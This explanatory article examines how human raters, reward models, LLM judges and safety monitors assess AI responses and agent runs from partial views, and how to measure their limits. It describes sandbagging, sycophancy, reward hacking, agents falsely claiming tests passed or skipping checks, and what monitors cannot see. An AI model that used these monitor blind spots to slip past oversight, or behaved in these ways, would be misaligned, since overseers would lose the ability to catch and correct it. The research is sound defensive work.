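# Judging AI Responses Without the Full Conversation

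## What does a judge of an AI response get to see?

Companies that build AI assistants train, test and supervise them using verdicts on what the assistants write and do. Each verdict comes from a judge, which can be a person or a program and often has only an incomplete record of what happened. A person may get only the last few messages of a long conversation. A program that approves or blocks the commands of an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment system) may get the commands without the files the agent had just read. The missing part would sometimes have reversed the verdict, and the judge usually can't tell whether it would have.

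### Four kinds of judge

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA collects judgments from human raters. Three to five people each read a conversation and two candidate replies to its last message, mark their preference on a six-point scale, and explain their choice in a sentence or two. They can also reject both replies. The data set holds just over 40,000 comparisons, which NVIDIA used to train reward models.

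A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number instead of text, with higher numbers for responses that raters would probably prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two uses for this score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses from the assistant being trained, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N selection, the assistant writes N responses to the same request, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

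A large language model (LLM) can judge responses without special training. A developer gives it written instructions, the conversation and one or two responses, and asks for a grade. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and WildBench use these grades to rank assistants, and some developers use such grades as training data in place of human preferences.

A monitor is an automated judge that looks for harmful or unauthorised behaviour while a system is in use. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, has a monitor that checks risky actions before they run. If the monitor rejects an action, the action is blocked and the agent has to look for another approach.

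A wrong verdict does more harm in some of these jobs than in others. One careless comparison among 40,000 barely changes a reward model, whereas one careless approval by a monitor can lead to the deletion of a production database. But a large number of comparisons only dilutes errors that are independent. If every rater lacked the same message, their errors all push the reward model in the same direction.

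### Turns, trajectories and views

A turn is one message by the user or the assistant. Agents also call tools, so the record of an agent's work is a trajectory, the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. The context of a response is everything before it that bears on it, including instructions, earlier turns and tool results. A view is the part of the record that a given judge receives, and a partial view leaves out some of the context.

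In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) treats a judge as a function that takes a view of an agent's trajectory and returns a verdict. One trajectory has many views, and Mohammadi compares one that includes every step with one that holds only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Grading methods for agents that operate phones differ in the same way. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes one method that gives the judge every screenshot with the taps marked on it, and another that gives it only the last screen.

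One invented but ordinary example is a fourteen-turn conversation about cooking. The assistant opens with a greeting, and in turn 2 the user asks for help with a week of dinners and mentions a nut allergy that includes peanuts. They then discuss soups, rice and a birthday cake. In turn 12 the user asks what to put on noodles tonight, in turn 13 the user adds that it has to be quick, and in turn 14 the assistant gives a recipe for peanut sauce. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on a similar case, in which a user who wants a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes.

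In an agent version of this example, the assistant orders the ingredients from a grocer through a tool, and in turn 14 it writes only that dinner is on its way.

| View | What it contains | What a judge can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Turns 1 to 14 | The recipe could put this user in hospital |
| Start cut off | Turns 7 to 14 | A quick recipe that suits the request |
| End cut off | Turns 1 to 10 | The user has an allergy, but there is no recipe to judge |
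| Last exchange | Turns 12 to 14 | A quick recipe that suits the request |
| Final reply alone | Turn 14 | A clear recipe with peanuts, for nobody in particular |
| Agent version, request and final reply | Turns 12 to 14, without the order | Dinner is on its way |
| Agent version, user's messages and tool calls | The user's turns and the grocery order | Peanuts, ordered for someone who cannot eat them |

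The view in the last row omits everything the assistant wrote but still contains both facts that matter, so a smaller view is not necessarily worse.

Missing context can also make a good response look bad. Suppose the user had asked in turn 12 for satay sauce, which normally contains peanuts, and the assistant had given a version made from sunflower seeds without explaining why. A judge with the whole conversation would recognise a careful answer. From the last exchange alone it looks like a botched recipe. Mohammadi measured something similar with a simulated customer-support agent. An LLM judge that received only the request and the final reply flagged 33 of 100 faultless runs, although its instructions warned that unseen steps were no evidence of failure. With every step in view, and instructions to check each one, the same model flagged none. (The instructions changed along with the view,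 so the view may not deserve all the credit.)

### What a reward model computes when the context is shorter

A reward model's score is a function r(x, y) of a context x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

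Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' preferences as probable as possible.

The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A piece of context therefore matters to a comparison only when it changes the two responses' scores by different amounts. The fact that the user is cooking for two probably doesn't matter, but the allergy does, because it sharply lowers the score of the peanut sauce and leaves the score of a tomato sauce unchanged.

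When the model receives a shortened context x′ instead of x, it computes r(x′, y) and gives a response the same score for every conversation that shortens to x′. If x′ contains only the two requests in turns 12 and 13, the model cannot distinguish the allergic user from anyone else who wants quick noodles. More training cannot fix this, because the inputs are identical.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose one such user in fifty has a nut allergy, and raters choose between a peanut sauce and a tomato sauce. Raters who read the whole conversation prefer the peanut sauce 70% of the time for ordinary users and 1% of the time for allergic ones. A reward model that also gets the whole conversation can learn to score the peanut sauce 0.85 higher than the tomato sauce for ordinary users and 4.6 lower for allergic ones. A reward model that gets just x′ can only fit the average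 preference, 68.6%, so it scores the peanut sauce 0.78 higher for everyone. If the raters had also read only x′, the gap would have been 0.85. Showing raters the whole conversation therefore reduces the gap by only 0.07, and the reward model still ranks the peanut sauce first for allergic users, even though it could kill them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning that it shaped the preferences but never reaches the reward model. They prove that standard training then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare all pairs equally often. How badly a response loses hardly affects its score, so anaphylactic shock and a mild dislike of peanuts each count as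 one lost comparison. Their own example is a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less, even to the students who need it.

### How context goes missing

The simplest reason a judge sees only part of a conversation is its length. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training software sets a maximum number of them. Cutting a record to fit is called truncation. The reward-training code in the software library EasyDeL keeps the end of an over-long record by default, but can keep the start instead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, discard every conversation over 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, before they train a reward model. This spares the model misleading fragments, but it also means the model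 never trains on a long conversation. Human raters can face limits too. The contexts that Wang and colleagues gave their raters stop at 2,000 words.

In other designs, only the last turn is judged. Li and colleagues observe that the common preference data sets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of conversation pairs that differ only in the final turn, because asking people to compare two long conversations is very expensive. A rater or reward model may still see the earlier turns, but reading them helps only if the two final replies treat them differently.

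The usual way to save effort when judging an agent is to judge only its final reply. In Mohammadi's support desk, an agent can refund the correct amount without first checking that the customer was eligible, and its reply to the customer is word for word the same as if it had checked.

A judge's input is sometimes incomplete by accident. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026), the software that prepared the input omitted every structured tool call, which left 53 of 60 steps blank.

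Other omissions are deliberate. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into approving a bad action, and removes tool results because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent got the job's identifier from a database query or made it up. Still, when Anthropic put the prose and tool results back, the monitor did worse on a test set of actions that overstepped what the user wanted. Anthropic also tried showing the monitor only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, as in the sunflower-seed example.

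Timing also limits what a judge can see, since a judge that has to act during a run cannot see what happens afterward. *Counsel* (2026), a data set for testing judges of agents, imitates this by giving its LLM judge the information that the agent had at each step and nothing from later steps.

The evidence a judge needs may also be in a separate record. The user may have mentioned the allergy last week, in another conversation. Anthropic describes a similar problem within a single job. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the subagent's record opens with the first agent's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs a check at the moment of delegation, while the original request is still in view. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) points to a harder case, in which no single transcript contains the fault because the fault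 is a difference between two runs, as when a model behaves better because it believes someone is watching.

Finally, a judge can have the material and skip it. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which the agent asked permission for each command. Partway through, the organisers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous one, which the testers refused 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and Anthropic sells the automated alternative, so the exact rates may not carry over to developers at work, but these limitations don't explain the decline within sessions as easily.

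### Absent or unused

Those testers had the dangerous command on the screen but did not take it into account. A judge that receives only turns 12 to 14 is not shown the allergy. Both end in the same wrong verdict, so a score for the judge does not show whether it failed to use the information or never received it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a thin record and a weak method produce the same number.

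Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found, while building their test, that a judge can fail to use information it has been given. They first gave an LLM judge the full conversation and the criteria for passing, and its verdicts agreed with those of human raters about 36% of the time. A judge that failed every response without reading it would have agreed about twice as often, because the assistants failed roughly three quarters of the tests. Next they had people write one yes-or-no question per test, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts, and gave the judge only that question and the final response. Agreement rose to about 94%. The full conversation had already included the allergy, but the question made clear that it mattered. The judges were 2024 models, and newer ones may need less help. This method also required someone to read the conversation to write the question.

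Xu separates cases where the transcript lacks the evidence a judge needs from cases where the judge misses evidence that is there. In both, an assistant tells a customer a personal detail that may belong to another customer. In one condition, the wrong value is exactly as plausible as the right one, so no judge could tell a leak from a correct answer using the transcript alone. Nine LLM monitors scored about 50%, no better than guessing. In another condition, the leaked value is of the wrong kind, such as a blood group where a delivery address should be. A twenty-line program catches all of these leaks, but the monitors averaged 59% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of leaks flagged and the share of clean cases passed). When Xu told them to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, their average rose to 84%. The same hint left them at chance in the first condition.

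A hint like that can be used to test other judges. It adds nothing about the case itself, so if it improves the verdict, the judge had the evidence in view and wasn't using it. Telling a judge to compare the recipe with everything the user has said about food may correct the verdict if the judge sees the whole conversation, but it can't help if the view starts at turn 12. The view must contain the relevant information, but not necessarily the message that first gave it. If the assistant had said in turn 9 that the birthday cake was free of nuts, as the user needed, a judge whose view began at turn 7 could still infer the allergy.

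## Which failures can no judge detect from a partial view?

Some partial views settle the verdict and others don't help at all, but many give the judge some evidence. If the assistant had suggested peanut noodles and added that sunflower seeds would also work, a judge who saw only that reply would have a faint hint of an allergy. Xu measures such hints by comparing the views produced by faultless cases with those produced by faulty ones. The more alike the two groups are, the worse the best possible judge does.

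### The ceiling on a judge's accuracy

The number is the total variation distance, or TV. Any description that a view either fits or doesn't, such as "the reply includes an order number", fits some share of the faultless cases and some share of the faulty ones. TV is the largest gap between those two shares that any description, however complicated, can produce. It is 0 when both groups produce each view equally often, and 1 when no view occurs in both.

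Suppose 80% of faultless replies and 60% of faulty ones include an order number, and the replies are alike in every other way. TV is then 0.2. The judge's best policy is to pass replies that have an order number and flag the rest. This passes 80% of the faultless replies and flags 40% of the faulty ones, for a balanced accuracy of 60%.

The general rule is that balanced accuracy (BA) cannot exceed ½ + ½TV, and the proof takes a few lines. Let P₀ be the distribution of views from faultless cases and P₁ the distribution from faulty ones. A judge passes some set of views, A, and flags all others. It therefore passes a share P₀(A) of the faultless cases and flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of the faulty ones:

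$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\big[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\big] \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The last step holds because TV is by definition the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take. A judge reaches the ceiling by passing exactly those views that are more common among faultless cases. Deciding doubtful views at random doesn't help, because a randomized judge is a mixture of deterministic judges, and none of them beats the ceiling. The inequality is a classical result, which Xu uses as a yardstick for safety monitors.

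The proof applies to any judge, however capable. If the judge sees only turn 14, its view of an allergic user who gets the peanut sauce recipe is identical to its view of a user without the allergy who gets the same recipe. TV is therefore 0, and the ceiling on accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, even for a better model, a panel of models or an allergy expert.

The ceiling depends on which faultless cases are in the comparison. If half of the ordinary users get a tomato sauce instead, the word "peanut" becomes evidence of a fault. TV rises to 0.5 and the ceiling to 75%, which a judge reaches by flagging every peanut recipe. If one conversation in fifty is faulty, that judge raises 490 false alarms per thousand conversations to catch 20 real faults. Its score doesn't reflect this, because balanced accuracy gives faulty and faultless cases equal weight however rare the faults are.

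Adding material to a view never lowers the ceiling on a judge's performance, since the judge can always ignore the addition. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) derives the same rule for monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. A judge's actual scores can still fall, as they did when Anthropic put tool results back into its Claude Code monitor's view.

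Outside a constructed test, nobody can calculate TV exactly, because nobody knows the two distributions. A judge's score gives only a lower bound on TV, so a low score doesn't show that TV is low. If any judge reaches 85% balanced accuracy from a view, for example, TV must be at least 0.7.

### What the view lacks, what the judge doesn't know and what it doesn't use

Suppose a judge sees the whole conversation, and the recipe calls for groundnut paste. A judge that has never learned that groundnuts are peanuts will pass the recipe for lack of knowledge. Another judge may know this perfectly well and pass the recipe anyway. Xu separates these two errors, and the ones that the view makes unavoidable, by splitting the distance between a judge's accuracy and 100%:

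$$1-\mathrm{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})}_{\text{not in the view}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_K)}_{\text{not known}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV}_K)-\mathrm{BA}}_{\text{not used}}$$

TV_K is the largest gap between the two groups that a judge could find using only its own knowledge. If TV is 0.8, TV_K is 0.6 and the judge scores 65%, 10 points of its 35-point shortfall are unavoidable with that view, 10 come from missing knowledge, and 15 come from information it had but didn't use. Calculating TV_K requires first deciding what counts as the judge's knowledge, which is partly guesswork for a real judge.

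### Nine monitors against the ceiling

To measure the parts separately, Xu needed tests with a known TV. The tests with leaked customer details cover 40 kinds of detail, each with four interchangeable values. The software draws two of the four at random, then picks one of the two, with equal probability, as the customer's own. Leaked and correct values therefore have the same distribution, so TV is exactly 0.

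Xu then replaced a fraction of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as an address. TV equals that fraction, so the ceiling is 75% when half of the leaked values are of the wrong kind and 100% when all of them are. The 20-line program, which checks whether the value is on the list for its field, reached the ceiling at every fraction tested.

The nine LLM monitors scored at chance when TV was 0, which was the best possible result, but when TV was 1 they averaged only 60.9% and the best reached 70%. A third version of the test isolated the effect of missing knowledge. The leaked value was of the right kind, but the software drew it from one designated entry on its list. A judge that knew which entry this was could have caught every leak, but the monitors had no way to know and averaged 49.8%.

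| Leaked value | Ceiling | Monitors' average | Main part of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right kind, chosen by coin toss | 50% | About 50% | 50 points not in the view |
| Right kind, always the designated entry | 100% | 49.8% | 50 points not known |
| Wrong kind | 100% | 60.9% | 39 points not used |

The hint to check whether the value suited its field closed 61% of the gap for the seven models Xu tested with it. They still fell 16 points short of the ceiling, and Xu does not explain why. The models may lack the ability to close the rest of the gap, or they may need a further instruction that nobody has tried.

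The nine models tested were already old when Xu's paper appeared in September 2026. They include GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, a DeepSeek chat model, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and Mistral Small 3.2 (June 2025). The more capable models were not noticeably closer to the ceiling, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The result at TV 0 is a theorem, so it doesn't depend on the models' age. The 39 unused points were measured on these particular models with a particular prompt, and current models may well do better.

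Newer judges also have trouble with a harder task, finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested judges on failed runs mixed with some successful ones as decoys. Judges from the GPT-6 family named a faulty step in 46 of 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of 10 successful ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 59%. This figure is rough because there were only ten decoys, and a successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later repaired. The judges also disagreed about where the fault was. GPT-5.5 and the older OpenAI o3 picked the same step in 21 of 57 runs.

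LLM judges can also be wrong about whether a view lacks the evidence needed to detect a failure. In the first version of the tests, Xu wrote the correct and leaked values by hand, and two leading models certified that nobody could tell them apart in any of the 40 cases. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the leaked value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one, so a monitor could beat chance by flagging big numbers. Some monitors had evidently been doing so, because three of Xu's findings no longer held once the coin toss replaced the handwritten pairs. People who design such tests should therefore prove that a view lacks the evidence rather than rely on a judge's opinion.

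### Faults that no single run can prove

A leaked address of the right kind is an instance of a more general problem. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) contrast rules that a checker can apply to one run at a time, such as a ban on writing to the network after reading a file, with noninterference. Noninterference requires that users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. To check a run against that rule, a checker must know what the low-clearance users would have seen if the high-clearance users had done nothing, and that information belongs to a different run. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty, meaning a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce.

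One published example compares a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, chosen unpredictably, with a system that always outputs the secret bit. The first satisfies the policy that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret, and the second violates it. An observer who sees one run with the output 1 can't tell which system produced it.

Researchers classify these requirements by the number of runs a checker has to compare. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) arranges them in a hierarchy in which each level takes one more run than the last. Noninterference is on the second level because two runs are enough to prove a violation. If the runs differ only in the secret input and the low-clearance user can tell them apart, information has leaked. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) deals with another security policy whose violations can take four runs to prove.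 Other requirements have no such limit. For example, Clarkson and Schneider also discuss a cap on a service's mean response time, where the mean is taken over every run.

Several worries about AI systems concern what a model would have done under other conditions. A model that performs badly on purpose in a test of its abilities (sandbagging) differs from an incapable one only in that it would have done better in a different situation. A sycophantic assistant agrees with users because they have already stated their opinion. If the user happens to be right, its answer may be word for word what an honest assistant would have written.

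A single run can suggest a fault, even though no single run proves one. If a customer in Norway gets a delivery address in Brazil, the address is probably someone else's, though a legitimate explanation is possible. Xu separates the logical claim from the statistical one. The logical claim is only that some faultless system could have produced the same run, while TV measures how often such runs come from faultless systems in practice.

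### Running the agent again

The obvious way to look for a fault that consists of a difference between runs is to run the agent again. Xu repeated each request with the other customer's data changed and gave some monitors both transcripts. Some of these monitors also got a rule to block the reply if the stated value differed between the runs and approve it if the value was the same. Other monitors got only one transcript and were told to imagine the second run before applying the rule. A last group got one transcript and the customer's correct value from storage.

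| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the stored correct value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

The imagined runs were useless. The monitor's imagined value matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, while picking at random from the four possible values would have matched 25%. Usually the monitor repeated the value it had already seen, then approved the reply because the two values matched. When it invented a different value, the rule required it to block the reply, but it did so only 15% of the time.

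Monitors that had the right evidence but no rule did surprisingly badly. One scored 49% even though it had the correct value. With the rule, all six models that received the stored value made no errors, so a judge with a trustworthy record of the right answer doesn't need a second run. Systems that keep such a record could look the answer up, but for many faults no such record exists.

The pattern also held outside invented transcripts. Xu exploited a real bug that made language model serving software deliver one customer's stored text to another, and again changed only the other customer. Monitors scored 51.0% with one run, 63.5% with two runs, and 92.6% with two runs and the rule.

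The method worked less consistently for sycophancy than for leaks. In the sycophancy test, the second run asks the same question with the user's opinion reversed, and a sycophantic assistant reverses its verdict too. Accuracy was 49.6% with one run, as the theory requires, and averaged 83.9% with two runs and a rule, though individual models scored anywhere from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini, which did very well on leaks, was at chance on sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 99% without the rule and 89% with it. A developer who validates this method for one kind of fault would have to validate it again for the next.

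Language models also word their replies differently each time, so a monitor that blocks on any difference would block nearly everything. Comparing only the requested detail avoids this. If each run draws the other customer's data at random from four values, a leak stays hidden only when every run draws the same value, which has a probability of ¼ for two runs. The ideal balanced accuracy is then ½(1 + ¾), or 87.5%, and the monitors reached 88.4%. With eight runs they reached 99.8%. Subtler faults take far more runs to detect. If the other customer's data only shifts the probability of some reply by ε, the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε², so a shift half as large takes four times as many runs.

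The narrow comparison is itself a partial view, so it misses leaks outside the detail it checks. When the leak was in a passing remark, monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 1.4% of cases. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4%, but also blocked 75.7% of the clean sessions. Xu proves that this trade-off between missing leaks and blocking clean sessions is unavoidable under simple assumptions. Suppose a leak is equally likely to appear in any of ten places in a reply, and each place varies harmlessly between runs 20% of the time. Checking one place gives a balanced accuracy of 54%, checking all ten gives 55%, and the best choice, four or five, gives only 58%. Comparing things that hardly vary between honest runs, such as the meaning of a field instead of its wording, avoids this problem.

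A judge that can't get a second run or a stored answer could say that it can't tell. Xu's monitors had that option on cases where TV was 0, and they took it 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B instead approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?* (2026) takes this decision away from the judge. It first tests whether the available measurements could distinguish one fault from another, and attempts a diagnosis only if they could. This seems safer, given how rarely Xu's monitors abstained.

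Some faults take more than two runs to detect. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, argue from the theory of hyperproperties that judges reading one run at a time must miss them. By Xu's account, they pool evidence from 10 to 600 runs to find abuse spread over many requests, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Their method uses existing runs, whereas Xu's requires changing an input and running the system again. Xu objects to treating detection from single runs as entirely impossible, since a judge can still catch the leaks that look out of place.

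### The least context that reveals each failure

To detect most faults, a judge needs only two or three particular pieces of a single run, but these may be far apart.

Broken rules are among the easier failures to detect. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's run against them. It works best for rules whose violations are directly visible in the run. The tool can't reliably predict how a long series of actions changed the software the agent was operating without running that software, so a judge of outcomes has to inspect the result itself.

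*MASIF* (2026), a study of unnoticed failures in teams of agents, describes an agent that opened a date filter on a website but never set the date. Faults like this became visible only through a later message from the coordinating agent. In other runs, a reviewer had to connect an agent's claim about its code or tests with evidence from much earlier.

When several agents read different sources, a contradiction between the sources can be lost before the final report. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) traces such contradictions through the records of a run and notes which agents read the conflicting claims, which passed them on and whether the report mentions the disagreement. Within one run, the hardest failures to detect are those with no single bad step. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) compared six systems for diagnosing agents' errors, and none recovered any of the annotated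 chain of errors in four long web-research runs, where the agents had mostly gone wrong in combining the evidence.

In the table, "least" means the smallest amount of material that would let a careful judge with the relevant knowledge recognise the fault. A reliable substitute, such as a later message that repeats the missing fact, would also work.

| Failure | Least context that reveals it |
|---|---|
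| A blood group given as a delivery address | The request and the reply |
| A peanut recipe for an allergic user | The reply and any message that reveals the allergy |
| An agent breaks one of its instructions | The instruction and the steps that break it |
| An agent skips a required check, and its reply is the same as if it had made it | The requirement and the full list of tool calls |
| An agent's actions leave a database in the wrong state | The request and the state of the database afterward |
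| A date filter opened but never set | The action and the later message that exposes it |
| A false claim that the tests passed | The claim and the earlier test output |
| A report that omits a conflict between its sources | The conflicting passages and the report |
| A wrong conclusion from long research, with no single bad step | Most or all of the trajectory |
| Another customer's address, as plausible as the right one | The reply and the stored address, or a second run with the other customer's data changed |
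| Agreement with a user only because of the user's stated opinion | A second run with the opinion reversed |
| Abuse divided among requests that each look harmless | Many runs, read together |

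## What do human raters miss when earlier context is withheld or goes unread?

A careful judge who sees only turns 2 and 14 can catch the peanut recipe. Human raters may never see turn 2, or they may get all fourteen turns and skim them. People still do much of the judging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of 86 agent systems in use relied mainly on human evaluation.

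### Forty film recommendations

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, ran what appears to be the first controlled experiment on how much of a conversation raters need. They took 40 conversations in which one person asks for a film and another recommends one, although the instructions to raters described the recommender as a dialogue system. They picked one reply from each conversation and asked crowd workers to rate its relevance and usefulness. For relevance, raters answered yes or no to whether the film fitted the user's request. For usefulness, they used a three-point scale and also saw the user's next message, because a user may dislike a film that fits the request.

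Every rater saw the user's latest message and the reply. Some saw nothing else, some also saw three earlier messages, and some saw seven, which Siro and colleagues treat as the full context. Messages averaged 14 words, so seven earlier messages added only about 100 words. Three raters answered each question in each condition. Including a second phase, the study collected 1,440 ratings from 78 workers. To catch careless work, the researchers asked how many messages the conversation contained and which film the reply mentioned last, and they rejected and replaced 10% of the assignments.

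Raters who saw no earlier messages rated more replies as relevant and more as useful than raters who did. If a user asks for "something similar", a rater who can't see the earlier messages has no grounds for objecting to any film the reply recommends, and apparently rates the reply favorably. But missing context doesn't make every judge lenient. Mohammadi's LLM judge flagged a third of the faultless runs when it saw only the request and the final reply.

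Many labels changed when raters saw seven earlier messages instead of none. The relevance label stayed the same for 61% of replies, and the usefulness label for only 15%. Some labels would have changed anyway, because the conditions used partly different raters. But two sets of ratings on a three-point scale that differed only by noise should match at least a third of the time, so the 15% match rate suggests that the earlier messages pushed the usefulness ratings in a consistent direction.

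### Agreement, and why it isn't correctness

Siro and colleagues had no record of what the original users thought of the recommendations, so they couldn't count wrong ratings. Instead they measured how well raters agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

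Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, had a person check an LLM's sorting of health questions into categories. The two agreed on 82% of the questions. There were many categories, so chance would have produced only 17% agreement, and kappa was (0.82 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.78. Suppose instead that two raters each call nine replies in ten relevant without reading any of them. They would also agree 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but their kappa would be 0. Real raters can come close to this. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), majorities of raters called 82% of simulated user messages natural, but kappa was 0.057.

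The table gives the kappas for both phases of the film study. The last three rows are from the second phase, in which raters saw no earlier messages but got a short substitute for them.

| What raters saw before the exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
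| A summary written by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A statement of the user's need, written by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as raters saw more of the conversation. Part of the rise may come from how kappa, the measure of agreement, corrects for chance. Raters without context said "relevant" more often, and when one label is much more common, more agreement is expected by chance, which lowers kappa. If two raters agree on 80% of replies, kappa is 0.60 when each label is equally common, but only 0.38 when both raters use one label 80% of the time.

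Raters' agreement on usefulness rose at first, then fell to its lowest point of the first phase when they saw seven messages. Siro and colleagues attribute this to conflicting evidence. Suppose a user mentions having seen *The Notebook*, the recommender suggests it anyway, and the user agrees to watch it. Raters who see only the end of the exchange have one clear sign that the suggestion was useful. If they see the whole exchange, they also know that the recommender ignored what the user had said, and they differ on how much that matters.

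The raters who knew least about the conversation agreed more on usefulness than those who knew most, partly because they all lacked the same facts. Similarly, three raters who see only the peanut recipe would probably all make the mistake of approving it.

The samples are also small. With 40 replies and a yes-or-no question, kappa for one pair of raters has a standard error of roughly 0.13, and averaging over several pairs reduces this only somewhat. Siro and colleagues tested whether each kappa differed from zero, but not whether they differed from each other. The drop from 0.68 to 0.56 could be due to chance. The shift towards favourable ratings and the changed verdicts are better reasons to think context matters.

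### Giving raters the first request instead

For the second phase, the researchers chose three substitutes meant to take less time to read than the conversation. The simplest was the user's first request, which software found by searching for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". GPT-4 wrote the other two, a one-sentence statement of what the user wanted and a summary less than half as long as the conversation.

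Raters who got the first request agreed more on both questions than raters who got the seven messages. GPT-4's statement of need didn't improve agreement, and raters who got it agreed less on usefulness than raters who got nothing. The summaries did a little better on relevance. The researchers discarded and regenerated 15 summaries that left out more than a third of the films mentioned, and raters complained that the summaries didn't convey how the user felt. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

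Giving raters the first request worked well partly because users in this data set tend to keep a single preference throughout, so their opening request contains most of what a rater needs to judge relevance. It would also work in the cooking example, where turn 2 contains both the request for dinners and the allergy. If the user had first mentioned the allergy in turn 5, raters with only the opening request would have approved the peanut sauce, and their agreement would have been high. Siro and colleagues warn that the label their raters agreed on may not always have been the most accurate.

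LLM judges also seem to benefit from a written statement of what the user needs. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that LLMs rating search results agreed with each other least when they were given only the search query.

### Other tests of withheld context

How much a rater loses depends on how often the earlier turns matter. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) estimates this by having an assistant answer the same last message with and without the conversation before it. An LLM judge found a material difference between the two answers in about 45% of cases (95% confidence interval 34% to 56%). The recommendation or conclusion changed in roughly a quarter of cases. In the other half or so, a rater who sees only the last message may not miss much.

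No direct replication of the film study with human raters seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the nearest test, *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,700 human ratings. They took single questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" and invented the missing context as follow-up questions and answers, which might reveal that the user has high blood pressure. Three raters then compared two assistants' responses to each question.

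When raters judged the same responses with this context, the average share who sided with the majority rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on which assistants they were comparing. None of the three increases was statistically significant. Raters with context also had to check each response against every item on the list before choosing, which may explain part of the increases. When they explained their choices, they relied slightly less on style and more on content.

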